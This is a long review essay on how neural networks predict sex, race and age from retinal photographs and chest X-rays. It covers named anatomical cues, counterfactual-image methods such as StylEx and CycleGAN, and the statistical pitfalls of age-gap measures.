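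### Repeating the result

In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, mostly eye doctors, trained a network without writing any code. They gave 173,819 UK Biobank photographs to a Google service that designs the network automatically. On later UK Biobank photographs, the network had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. Its accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

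Nearly all of that drop came from patients with disease at the fovea. The network was right for 69.4% of those 108 patients and for 85.4% of the other 144. For people with a healthy fovea, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point at the new hospital. This is good evidence that the network doesn't rely on a cue peculiar to UK Biobank, although both sets of photographs came from Topcon cameras and some people may be in both.

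Korot's team infer that the fovea is important for predicting sex. That is plausible, but a diseased fovea also makes a photograph unlike the training images. Blacking out part of an X-ray without retraining the network causes the same problem.

The network was also right for 77.0% of 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. Korot and colleagues attribute this to slight differences in brightness that people cannot see. A simpler explanation may be that some photographs were rejected because they were too blurred to show microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), but still showed the disc and the large vessels clearly.

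In one test photograph, the person's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex, and the network's prediction matched the genetic sex. This single case is weak evidence because the network is wrong about 13% of the time.

Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, trained new networks on photographs of Malay, Indian and Chinese adults in Singapore. The AUC was 0.87 for single photographs and 0.94 for individuals, who had about ten photographs per examination. If errors were independent from one photograph to the next, combining ten photographs would give an AUC above 0.99. The networks must therefore tend to make the same mistake in different photographs of the same person, as they would if some men's eyes resembled women's.

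The Singapore team also compared photographs centred on different parts of the retina:

| Centre of the photograph | AUC, under 65 | AUC, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Optic disc | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Macula | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Periphery | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The optic disc was not visible in 649 of the peripheral photographs, and for these the AUC was only 0.69. Betzler and colleagues conclude that the disc is the main structure the networks use. However, about 90% of the peripheral test photographs included the disc. If the training photographs were similar, the network had few examples from which to learn to predict sex without it. An AUC of 0.69 is also still above chance, so some information about sex lies elsewhere in the retina. In a Korean study that Betzler's team cite, erasing the fovea or the blood vessels also lowered the AUC.

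Results were worse in a more varied clinical population. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used 135,667 photographs and reached an AUC of 0.80. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to show the layers of the retina in depth, gave 0.84 from single cross-sections and 0.90 from whole volumes. OCT scans do not record the retina's colour, so a model can predict sex without it.

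The size of the training set seems to matter a lot. In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) compared several studies and found that the AUC rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training photographs.

| Study | Training photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
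| Betzler and colleagues | 137,511 | 0.87 per photograph |
| Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 | 0.68 and 0.79 on two collections |

The AUC rose by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in the number of photographs, from the smallest study in the comparison, with 1,746, to the largest. The Swiss result is well below this trend, probably because many of the patients had eye disease.

### Measuring named features

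Other researchers started with features that people can name and tested how well they predict sex. Takehiro Yamashita's team in Japan published the first such study, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, in 2020. They measured the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc (its shortest diameter divided by its longest) and the colour of the retina at several points. One colour measure was the share of red in the total brightness, which reflects tessellation, the pattern seen when the choroid's vessels show through the retina.

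The team combined the measurements with ridge regression, which chooses the weights *β* that maximise

$$\sum_i \left[y_i\,x_i\beta-\log\left(1+e^{x_i\beta}\right)\right]-\lambda\sum_j \beta_j^2$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the list of measurements for one eye, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The first part is the same loss that trains a network, with the sign reversed. The second part penalises large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns. To test the model, the researchers left out one eye at a time, fitted the weights to the others and predicted the sex of the person whose eye they had left out.

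The AUC for identifying sex was 0.78 in 112 eyes of people in their twenties. With so few eyes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.87. Women's optic discs were more oval, their arteries were closer to the fovea, and the area around the disc was greener and bluer. Men had more tessellation.

Delavari and colleagues object that the Japanese team tested about 40 features on the same eyes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences could be due to chance. This criticism is fair for the claims about single features but matters less for the overall AUC, because each prediction was for an eye that was not used to train the model.

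Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) published a comment on Yamashita's study under the same title. They trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs, where it identified sex with 82.9% accuracy, and used it to test several explanations. One was that the network detects a patchwork of cells in women's retinas. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, so different cells use different X chromosomes. If the network were detecting this patchwork, it should misclassify people with Turner syndrome, who are female but have a single X chromosome. It classified 33 of 36 photographs from this group as female, so the patchwork is not the main cue.

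The team then moved a grey square across each of 120 photographs and recorded how the prediction changed. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly changed the prediction in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half. They also marked the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the size of the two structures and the distance between them barely distinguished men from women. After examining hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly, they noticed that the angles between the vessels near the disc differed by sex.

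Yamashita's team had also found that vessel angles mattered, but explained this differently. They cited earlier research in which women's eyes were more rugby-ball-shaped, which brings the large vessels closer together. Because both teams found it, vessel angle is one of the better-supported differences. Dieck's team did not find the colour differences, but they had processed their photographs in a way that evens out colour. Their network was still accurate, which is further evidence that colour is not essential.

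### Childhood, height and eye length

Sex differences in retinal photographs should be small before puberty if sex hormones cause them. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, photographed 109 Japanese schoolchildren once a year and measured 54 features. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.56 at an average age of 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5.

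Each figure could be off by about 0.1, so the first two are indistinguishable from guessing, but the later rise was statistically significant. The differences in colour and artery position at age 11.5 resembled those in young adults. These results are consistent with puberty playing a role, although the study did not measure hormones or stages of development. Comparing photographs of the same adults before and after they begin hormone treatment would test this more directly, because their chromosomes would stay the same.

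The largest study of named features comes from the Japanese island of Kumejima. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, analysed 1,653 healthy right eyes of residents aged 40 or over. They combined 42 measurements into a "fundus sex index" from 0 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine). The average was 0.35 for men and 0.64 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group.

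The paper says the measurements identify sex with an accuracy of 80.4%, but this figure is probably an AUC of 0.80. If the distributions are bell-shaped, those averages and standard deviations imply an AUC of about 0.81 and an accuracy of only 74%. The Kumejima papers likewise describe Poplin's AUC of 0.97 as a probability or accuracy of 97%, but it corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%.

Men are taller than women and have longer eyes, so the index might simply reflect body size. The table gives the index's correlation with height and with eye length. A negative correlation means that taller people, or people with longer eyes, tended to have a more masculine index.

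| | Everyone | Men only | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | −0.40 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Eye length | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

The index correlates with height overall, but not within either sex, so the 42 features don't predict sex through height. This matters because height alone would predict sex in Kumejima with an AUC of about 0.93. Networks can also predict height from retinal photographs to some extent, but they could do that largely by recognising sex.

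Eye length has a real but small effect. Men's eyes were on average 0.43 mm longer than women's. Within each sex, an extra millimetre goes with an index about 0.034 lower, so the difference in eye length would account for a gap of about

$$0.43\times 0.034\approx 0.015$$

between men and women. The actual gap is 0.29, so eye length accounts for only about 5% of it.

Smoking could have been a more serious confounder, but it does not explain the fundus sex index. In Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, 69.5% of the men and 15.1% of the women smoked, so a model that detected only smoking could predict sex with an AUC of 0.77, nearly as high as with all 42 measurements. However, smokers and non-smokers of the same sex had almost the same index.

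Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had a somewhat more feminine index than other women. The researchers suggest that female hormones might be involved, but the evidence is weak because just 27 women had diabetes, the team ran many tests, and sex was the only factor that remained significant when they analysed all the factors together.

### From a network's cues to measurements

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), the published version of their preprint, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network to suggest features instead of choosing them from medical knowledge. They trained it to identify sex from photographs of healthy eyes, and it reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two collections. They then made heat maps, and altered photographs to make the network's output more strongly male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like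 lines and a sharper optic disc.

The team wrote down 14 hypotheses based on these pictures and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine passed, and the team tested those again on another 400 photographs. The table, from the preprint, shows the absolute difference between men and women in standard deviations.

| Measurement | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of branching points in the vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 |
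| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Total length of the vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Vessel coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Vessel coverage, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 |

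The first five of the nine measurements passed the second test. Men had more vessel branches and a darker area around the optic disc. The differences between men and women were much smaller in the second test because the team had picked the nine measurements that looked best in a small sample, which favours differences that are large by chance. The second test was therefore essential, and few studies of this kind include one.

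Only three of the five confirmed differences would remain significant in two-sided tests: the number of branches, the number of branching points and the brightness around the disc. The reported *p*-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The 400 photographs also came from only 297 people, and photographs of one person's two eyes are not independent evidence.

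The sex difference in vessel counts may partly reflect how the camera frames the eye. A retinal camera covers a fixed angle, so a photograph of a longer eye takes in more retina. Men's eyes in Kumejima were 1.8% longer than women's. If the same is true in Vancouver, where these photographs came from, and vessels are equally dense in both sexes, photographs of men would cover about 4% more retina and contain about 4% more branching points. Delavari's team counted 5% more. Eye length should not change the share of the photograph that vessels cover, which was 14.5% for both sexes. The team adjusted the area of the disc for magnification but described no such adjustment for the vessel counts.

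Vessels also appeared thicker in the "male" pictures, but Injety and colleagues measured vessels directly and found them slightly narrower in men. Pictures made by pushing a network's output towards "male" are a source of hypotheses, which is how Delavari's team treat them, not measurements of men's eyes.

The team later applied similar methods to diabetic eye disease. In Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, networks predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75 in men and women matched for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity. Heat maps highlighted the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that the disease itself may differ by sex. However, an earlier study, which the team had cited in 2023, used BagNet, a network designed to be easier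 to interpret, and also found that most of the evidence for "female" came from the macula and most for "male" from the disc, so the pattern may have little to do with diabetes.

### Teaching people to see the difference

If researchers have correctly identified the features, people should be able to learn them. Dieck's team built an online quiz with a short tutorial on vessel angles, 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54%, a small but statistically significant improvement over guessing. Ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else.

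Dieck and colleagues also note that top performers scored around 70%, but guessing alone could produce scores that high. A person who guesses on 50 photographs will typically score within 7 percentage points of 50%, and the best of 210 such guessers would be expected to score about 69%.

Delavari and colleagues had much more success. They asked 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical expertise to pick the man's eye from each of 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither significantly better than chance. Both groups then trained for about 15 minutes, learning about features such as the darker area around men's optic discs and practising on 50 pairs with feedback. Afterwards the ophthalmologists' performance had risen by 2.63 standard deviations. The standard deviation between people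 was about 7 to 11 percentage points, which suggests an accuracy of roughly 70% to 80% after training.

The share of man-woman pairs that the doctors judged correctly is equivalent to an AUC, so it can be compared directly with the network's. The doctors did about as well as the network, which had an AUC of 0.73 on photographs from the same hospital. Their performance is surprisingly good, because each of the five confirmed features alone would give an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.58. All five together would give about 0.65 if they were independent, but they aren't, because three of them describe nearly the same property of the vessels.

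The ophthalmologists must have used information that those five measurements don't capture. They may have learned other cues from the feedback, or judged the named features better than the software did. The pairs may also have been easier than average. The experiment shows that people can learn to identify sex from a retinal photograph, but it does not confirm that they use the five named features to do it.

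The experiments' designs explain only part of the difference in accuracy. Choosing between two photographs is easier than judging one, but 74% on pairs would still correspond to about 68% on single photographs, well above the quiz average of 54%. The training also covered different features, and people taking an online quiz may try less hard than participants in a laboratory study.

### How much remains unexplained

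The signal meets some of the criteria for new biology. Networks still predict sex fairly well on photographs from a different hospital, at least in healthy eyes, and networks have learned to predict sex in several countries and ethnic groups. Researchers have also measured some of the differences between the sexes without a network. The best supported differences are in the colour or brightness around the optic disc, which differed in the same direction in Japan and Vancouver, and in the angles of the vessels, which differed in Japan and UK Biobank. The evidence for differences in the shape and size of the disc is weaker.

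It is less clear that the signal is new. Before these networks existed, OCT studies had reported sex differences in retinal thickness, and other studies had found differences in the choroid and the shape of the eye, though ophthalmologists did not use them to tell men's eyes from women's. The choroid may also explain the difference in tessellation, and it came up again when Lang and colleagues used generated images to look for a network's cues.

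The networks could still be relying on traces of how staff took the photographs. Dieck's team mention a half-joking suggestion that networks detect eyelashes or mascara. A person's face could also affect how the camera lines up with the eye. The Singapore team widened the pupils with eye drops and cropped the black border from their photographs, which should have removed some such cues. None of these studies tested framing directly.

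The named features don't account for most of the networks' accuracy. For independent cues, the squared gap between the groups, in standard deviations, fairly measures the amount of evidence. The 42 measurements in Kumejima gave an AUC of 0.80, which corresponds to a squared gap of 1.4, while the network's 0.97 corresponds to 7.1. By this measure, the named features supply about a fifth of the evidence that the best networks use. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different people and cameras. Running both methods on the same photographs would give a better estimate.

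The other four-fifths could come from one strong cue that nobody has noticed or from many weak ones. Yamashita and colleagues favour many weak cues. Among the oldest schoolchildren they studied, only five of the 54 features differed significantly between boys and girls, yet all 54 together gave an AUC of 0.73. The steady gains from larger training sets also fit this explanation, since a network needs more examples to learn faint differences than obvious ones. Reaching an AUC of 0.97 would take about 80 independent cues as strong as the best of Delavari's five. That is a lot, but a retinal photograph contains far more detail than anyone has measured. Someone would probably have noticed a single strong cue by now, since Dieck's team inspected hundreds of correctly classified photographs and found only a modest difference in the angles of the vessels.

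## Generated images and descriptions that name a model's cues

Dieck's team looked for sex differences by studying photographs that a network had classified correctly, but faint differences are hard to spot by eye. Researchers can also train a second network to redraw an image until the first network's answer changes, and they have built software that describes in words how two sets of images differ. With these methods, they have largely explained one puzzling retinal prediction. For race and sex, they have produced ideas that still need testing.

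### Where and what

A heat map shows where the influential pixels are but not which of their properties mattered. If a map for race highlighted the collarbones, the cue could be their height, thickness or brightness, or a marker that a technician had placed nearby. *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out that heat maps are especially poor at showing properties such as size and colour. Yamashita and colleagues say the features behind sex prediction remain hard to identify even with heat maps, and this limitation may be one reason.

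A counterfactual image is a generated version of an image, altered to change a classifier's answer. Comparing it with the original shows what changed. *Explaining in Style* gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs. If enlarging a cat's pupils lowers the probability of "cat" by 10%, the classifier responds to pupil size.

A network's answer is easy to change, but harder to change in a way that people can interpret. Alterations too faint for people to see can be enough. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of an arbitrary dog also works, but it changes everything in the picture. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, therefore require the change to be minimal and realistic, and to give the classifier high confidence in its new answer.

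Making a counterfactual image realistic conflicts with keeping its edits minimal. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes a method that changes a classifier's answer with far smaller edits than the best generative models make. A realistic counterfactual therefore probably includes some edits that weren't needed to change the answer.

### A swollen macula

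The clearest success concerns diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the macula that can cause blindness. Doctors diagnose it from an OCT scan, which shows the thickness of the retina. Screening programmes often have only colour photographs, so graders look for hard exudates, yellow deposits of fat that often accompany the swelling. A network trained on graders' judgements of photographs detected the disease with an AUC of 0.74, which rose to 0.85 on the same photographs when the training labels came from OCT scans instead. The photographs apparently contained a sign of swelling that graders had missed.

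In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) looked for that sign in 7,072 photographs with matching scans. They cropped the photographs to circles of various sizes around the optic disc or the fovea, and trained a new network on each version. Most of the information came from the area around the fovea. Heat maps also highlighted that area but did not show what was different there.

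To find out, the team trained a CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of image. One network, *f*, turns photographs with the disease into photographs without it, and another, *g*, does the reverse. Further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell the results from real photographs, which pushes *f* and *g* to produce realistic ones. Training also reduces

$$L_{\text{cycle}}=\text{average}\,|g(f(x))-x|+\text{average}\,|f(g(y))-y|$$

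where *x* is a photograph with the disease and *y* is one without it. Removing the disease and then adding it back should restore the original photograph, which discourages unrelated changes. The team checked the results with a separate classifier that had played no part in training the CycleGAN. Otherwise the CycleGAN might have learned to change that classifier's answers with faint patterns unrelated to the disease.

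One translation was often enough to change the classifier's output, but people could hardly see the difference. Narayanaswamy and colleagues therefore applied the translation up to four times in a row, which exaggerated two changes. When they translated images toward the disease, exudates appeared, as expected, and the area around the fovea became lighter. Translating away from the disease reversed both changes. They think the darkening accentuates the natural dip at the fovea, which makes sense because swelling would tend to fill in the dip.

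They then tested this idea on real photographs. They measured the average red, green and blue inside ten circles centred on the fovea and gave only these 30 numbers to a small neural network.

| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average colours around the fovea | 0.76 |
| Whether exudates were present | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.82 |
| Cropped photograph | 0.85 |

The two named cues together nearly matched the full network, supplying about four-fifths of its evidence by the squared-gap measure used for sex prediction. But a version of the network also trained to predict other information about the patient reached an AUC of 0.89. The named cues supply less than three-fifths of that version's evidence, so part of the signal remains unexplained. The average colours also depend on pigmentation and lighting, so they may not measure swelling alone.

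This was an easier problem than race prediction because the label recorded a physical change in a known part of the eye, while a race label doesn't refer to any particular part of the body. The team could therefore judge whether a lighter fovea made sense.

### How StylEx works

A CycleGAN changes everything that separates two groups at once, so an obvious difference can hide a subtle one. StylEx, the method introduced in *Explaining in Style*, changes one property at a time. Lang and colleagues applied it to eight prediction tasks, including race from chest X-rays and sex from retinal photographs. They worked in four steps:

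1. Train a classifier. For race, they used 162,639 X-rays from MIMIC, which they describe as coming from critical care units. The network distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.96. For sex, they used 119,092 retinal photographs from UK Biobank, and the AUC was 0.94.
2. Train an image generator that the classifier guides. One network condenses an image into a list of numbers, and the generator redraws the image from that list and the classifier's answer. Training reduces $L_{\text{adv}}+0.1\,L_{\text{rec}}+0.1\,L_{\text{cls}}$. The first term penalises unrealistic images, the second penalises differences from the original image, and the third penalises any change in the classifier's answer.
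3. Search for influential attributes. The generator has 5,952 internal settings. The team discarded 2,048 that tended to produce coarse and often unrealistic changes. They moved each of the others up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, and counted how often the classifier's predicted probability moved by more than 0.15. They kept about ten settings per classifier.
4. Show the results to a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists. A clinician describes each change, the panellists search the literature in their own fields, and the whole panel then discusses what could explain the change.

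The third term in step 2 matters because a generator trained only to make realistic images may leave out fine details that a classifier depends on, and so could never reveal them as cues.

Step 3 can let through a setting that contributes little to the classifier's accuracy on real images. This step changes the setting by four standard deviations, and if the setting's values follow a bell curve, only about one image in 30,000 would naturally lie that far above the average. The classifier also had to respond in only about 10% of the images in both groups, or 20% in one group.

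StylEx found cues that doctors already knew. For cataracts, it altered the spokes of cloudiness that extend from the edge of the lens towards its centre. It also exposed a confounder in photographs of the outside of the eye, where adding eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The team had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and eyeliner raised the predicted chance of "female" too. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex.

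### Bones, lungs and collarbones

Lang and colleagues report that the classifier's estimated probability of a patient being Black rose when the bones stood out more, and fell when the upper lungs were larger or when the collarbones were higher relative to the tops of the lungs.

The panel's radiologist suggested that denser bones explain the first effect. The panel could not say how far nutrition, environment or unmeasured artefacts account for the racial difference in average bone density. Another panellist wondered whether posture or variations in anatomy might explain the effect. Exposure and processing could also explain it, since they affect the contrast between bone and soft tissue. The clipping test by Gichoya's team does not rule out the bones as an explanation, because their outlines would have remained visible after clipping.

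Burns's team found that images of Black patients had fewer pixels in a bright range that the team associated with bone. This does not necessarily contradict the previous result, because a bone stands out when it is brighter than the tissue around it, even in an image that is dark overall.

To explain the upper-lung cue, the panel considered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which can enlarge the lungs. Some studies have found less COPD among Black people, while others have found that doctors screen Black patients for it less often. The panel classed the cue as a likely confounder and wrote that there are no known racial differences in lung volume. That is hard to reconcile with measured differences in average lung volume, which earlier research partly traced to sitting height. The panel may have meant that no innate difference is known. Differences in trunk proportions are also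 a plausible explanation for the cue, but the panel does not seem to have considered them.

The collarbones led the panel to the way staff take X-rays. Collarbones often appear higher in bedside (AP) images than in standing (PA) ones. Black Americans have higher rates of hospital admission, so the panel expected more bedside images of Black patients, and therefore higher collarbones. StylEx showed the reverse, and so did the training data:

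| Group | Bedside (AP) images |
|---|---|
| White | 75.9% |
| Asian | 72.1% |
| Black | 68.9% |
| Hispanic | 66.1% |

The view can therefore explain the direction of the effect, but it is a very weak cue. Among all non-Black patients, 75.1% of images were taken at the bedside. A model that detected only the view would separate Black patients from the others with an AUC of 0.53. If collarbone height is an important cue, most of its influence must come from something other than the view, such as posture or build.

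The panel also considered a curved upper spine as an explanation. It is common in people with fragile bones and makes the collarbones appear lower. Fragile bones are less common among Black patients, so this explanation would again predict higher collarbones for them, the opposite of the StylEx result.

The panel discussed only some of the changes that StylEx found. One expert in each field chose which to present, partly by how clear and physically plausible they looked. The team also reports that experts could not describe or explain some of the generated changes. Those might well include a cue unknown to medicine, so the list of three probably favours familiar explanations.

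### The choroid and sex

Making the vessels of the choroid more visible in the retinal photographs raised the model's predicted probability of "male". Lang and colleagues say that earlier research found the opposite. Their panel suggested that the men and women in UK Biobank might differ in short-sightedness or retinal pigmentation, since both affect how clearly the choroid shows through.

The StylEx result may not conflict with earlier research. All four studies that the paper cites at this point are about the thickness of the choroid, not how visible its vessels are in a photograph. Japanese researchers who measured visibility more directly found more tessellation in men, which is the same direction as the StylEx result. This agreement makes the cue more credible because the two teams used different methods in different populations.

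It also weakens the claim that the difference is new. Lang's team described the sex differences they found as "previously unknown" in their abstract, but the Japanese study had appeared in 2020. They seem to have used StylEx to rediscover a known difference here, which is good evidence that the method works.

### Edits that change too much

A convincing generated image can still mislead. Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026), in *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, tested this on OCT scans from people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. They edited scans to show a different disease state, which should not change the person's identity or sex. One classifier predicted whether the original and edited scans showed the same eye, and another predicted the person's sex from each scan. Four trained readers also judged 240 pairs each.

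All three editing methods produced realistic scans and changed the disease about equally well. One of them, which adds noise to a scan and then removes it according to a new description, often changed identity too. When the team tuned that method only for realism and successful editing, readers thought the original and edited scans showed different eyes more often than the same eye. Stronger edits also changed the predicted sex more often.

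The method that best preserved identity was trained on pairs of real scans showing the same person at different times. Researchers can collect such pairs for a disease that progresses, but nobody has pairs of images that show one person as both Black and White, so methods for generating race counterfactuals have to rely on assumptions. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025), for example, assumes that an image depends on race and on other factors, such as anatomy and imaging conditions, that are independent of race.

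That assumption fails in the data that Lang's team used, where White patients had more bedside images than Black patients. A generator trained on those X-rays could learn to make an image look somewhat more like a bedside X-ray whenever it makes the patient "White". Ilanchezian and colleagues raise a similar problem with GANs, the family of generators that includes StylEx, because their internal settings tend to mix traits of the patient with camera type, image quality and lighting. Their own generator is a diffusion model, a newer type, and experts could not tell its retinal photographs from real ones. However, realistic images can still mix a patient's traits with whatever accompanies them in the training data.

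### Putting the difference into words

*RadDiff*, which a Stanford team released in January 2026, describes differences in words. The system compares two sets of chest X-rays and lists what is more common in the first. A part called the proposer draws 20 images at random from each set. One AI model writes a short report on each image, and another uses the reports and images to suggest differences. A second part, the ranker, then scores each suggestion *c* on all the images in both sets, A and B:

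$$s_c=\text{average}_{A}\,v(x,c)-\text{average}_{B}\,v(x,c)$$

Here *v(x, c)* measures how well image *x* matches the phrase *c*, according to a model trained to match chest X-rays with text. The highest-scoring phrases go back to the proposer, which zooms in on the relevant parts of the images and refines its suggestions.

The team tested RadDiff on 57 pairs of image sets with a known difference, such as an enlarged heart in one set and a normal heart in the other. Its top description scored 47%, with partial matches counted as half. A general-purpose predecessor scored 2%. RadDiff scored 61% on the easy pairs and 23% on the hard ones. A correct description appeared somewhere in its full list about 90% of the time, but RadDiff often ranked a wrong one above it.

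The team trained a network to classify patients as White, Asian or Black from their X-rays, and it was right about 75% of the time. They then took the images it had labelled White or Asian with a probability above 0.95 and used RadDiff to compare the two sets. The White set had more implanted ports for delivering drugs, breathing tubes at a particular height, large hiatal hernias (where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest) and overinflated lungs. The Asian set had more normal findings. The team concluded that the network distinguishes racial groups by confounders related to how the images were acquired, not by anatomy.

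The lists do not support that conclusion. Hernias and overinflated lungs are features of the patient's body, while ports and breathing tubes are signs of treatment, not of how staff took the image. None of the differences listed for race involves exposure, contrast, the machine or the view. The lists are also inconsistent, since the Asian set supposedly has both "well-expanded lungs" and more low lung volumes.

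RadDiff was also unlikely to name an acquisition cue if there was one, because it was instructed to use precise medical terms and eliminate artefacts. Software that relies on the language of radiologists' reports will also tend to miss ordinary anatomy, since those reports rarely describe the shape of a healthy rib or the amount of muscle over the shoulder. The absence of ordinary anatomy from the lists is therefore very weak evidence that the network did not use it.

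The choice of images is another problem, because those that a classifier labels with near certainty may be unusual, and cues common in them may matter little for other patients. The two sets can also differ in ways that the classifier never used. RadDiff listed overinflated lungs as a feature of the older group in the team's comparison of Covid-19 patients, but the team did not match the White set and its comparison set for age, so the White set may simply have contained older people.

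The Stanford team also describes the normal findings in the Asian set as a sign that the network underdiagnoses Asian patients. But the network predicted race and made no diagnoses, and the Asian patients in the set may have been healthier.

Tests by Gichoya's team showed that recorded illness is too weak a cue to explain the best race predictions. RadDiff may have described part of what a fairly weak classifier learned, or only how the patients it labelled most confidently differed. Researchers could check how much of RadDiff's list is noise by running it on two random halves of the White set, where any highly ranked differences would be false alarms.

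### From a cue to a cause

Counterfactual images are better evidence about a model than about the body. If adding eyeliner to many photographs changes a classifier's output, the classifier probably responds to eyeliner, whatever the reason. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used such images to detect shortcut learning in a medical classifier. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang and colleagues likewise aim to explain what a classifier has learned, including any biases from its training data, rather than what truly distinguishes the groups. They call their results hypotheses and say the method was not designed to establish causes.

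RadDiff's results are weaker evidence, even about the model, because the system never changes an image to see whether the classifier's prediction changes. Researchers could combine the two approaches, for example by generating X-rays with and without a port and comparing the race predictions.

The next step for race would be to measure the cues in real images, as Narayanaswamy's team did for the swollen macula. Researchers could measure the contrast of the ribs, the size of the upper lungs and the height of the collarbones in ordinary X-rays, then see how well they predict race together. If the three cues were independent and equally strong, each would need an AUC of about 0.85 for the three together to match the classifier's 0.96. Repeating the measurements within a single view, and in patients of similar age and build, would then show how much of each racial difference remains.

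## Predicted age as a marker of health

Researchers count a network's errors in predicting race or sex as mistakes, but they often treat its errors in predicting age as information about the patient's health. The age gap is the age a model predicts from an image minus the person's actual age. If a network predicts 58 from a 50-year-old's chest X-ray, the gap is +8, and the usual claim is that this person's body is ageing faster than normal. The approach is also common in brain imaging. *Estimation of brain age delta from brain imaging* explains that a brain shrunk by disease looks older than it is.

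Doctors know several signs of age on a chest X-ray. For example, the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, becomes more winding and calcified. In *Deep learning-based age estimation from chest X-rays indicates cardiovascular prognosis*, Ieki, Ito and colleagues (2022) made heat maps for their age-estimating network, which highlighted the upper middle of the chest, near the aorta, along with the breastbone, collarbones and shoulders. On 245 Japanese X-rays, the network was still far more accurate than doctors, with an error of 5.0 years compared with 10.1 for the averaged estimate of seven doctors.

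### Gaps without biology

Networks tend to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people. *Mind the gap* explains this with the extreme case of a model that can learn nothing about age from its data. Such a model minimizes its errors by predicting an age in the middle of the range for everyone, which is too high for young people and too low for old people. A better model's predictions are closer to people's true ages but still skewed toward the middle.

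Suppose the average age is 60 and predictions shrink towards it by a factor of 0.8:

$$\text{predicted age}=60+0.8\,(\text{age}-60)$$

A typical 40-year-old then has a predicted age of 44 (a gap of +4) and a typical 80-year-old has a predicted age of 76 (a gap of −4), even though nobody in this example is ageing unusually fast or slowly.

The factor of 0.8 is realistic. If a network's predictions minimize squared error, the factor equals *R*², the share of the variation in age that they account for. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* (Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) reports an *R*² of 0.80 on photographs of 71,343 UK Biobank participants. The average error was 2.85 years, a little lower than the 3.26 years that Poplin's team reported.

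Shrinkage can create false findings whenever researchers compare groups of different ages. In *Deep learning-derived biological age from preoperative chest radiographs predicts mortality*, Stambollxhiu, Kumpf and colleagues (2026) studied 1,269 heart patients in Munich with CXR-Age, a network that estimates "biological age" from chest X-rays. The average gap was −5.9 years for patients who received a new aortic valve through a catheter and +2.2 years for the other patients, most of whom had open surgery. The team writes that the catheter patients appeared biologically younger than their actual age.

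The catheter patients were also much older, with an average age of 80.2 against 65.4. Across all the patients, the correlation between predicted and actual age was 0.77, and the standard deviations were 7.5 and 12.7 years. Predicted age therefore rose by only

$$0.77\times\frac{7.5}{12.7}\approx 0.45$$

years for each year of actual age. The average patient was 71.5 and had a gap of −1.1. Starting from there, shrinkage alone gives a gap of about −5.9 at age 80.2 and +2.2 at age 65.4, the same as the reported figures. The gaps therefore reveal nothing about the two groups except their ages.

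### Correcting the gap

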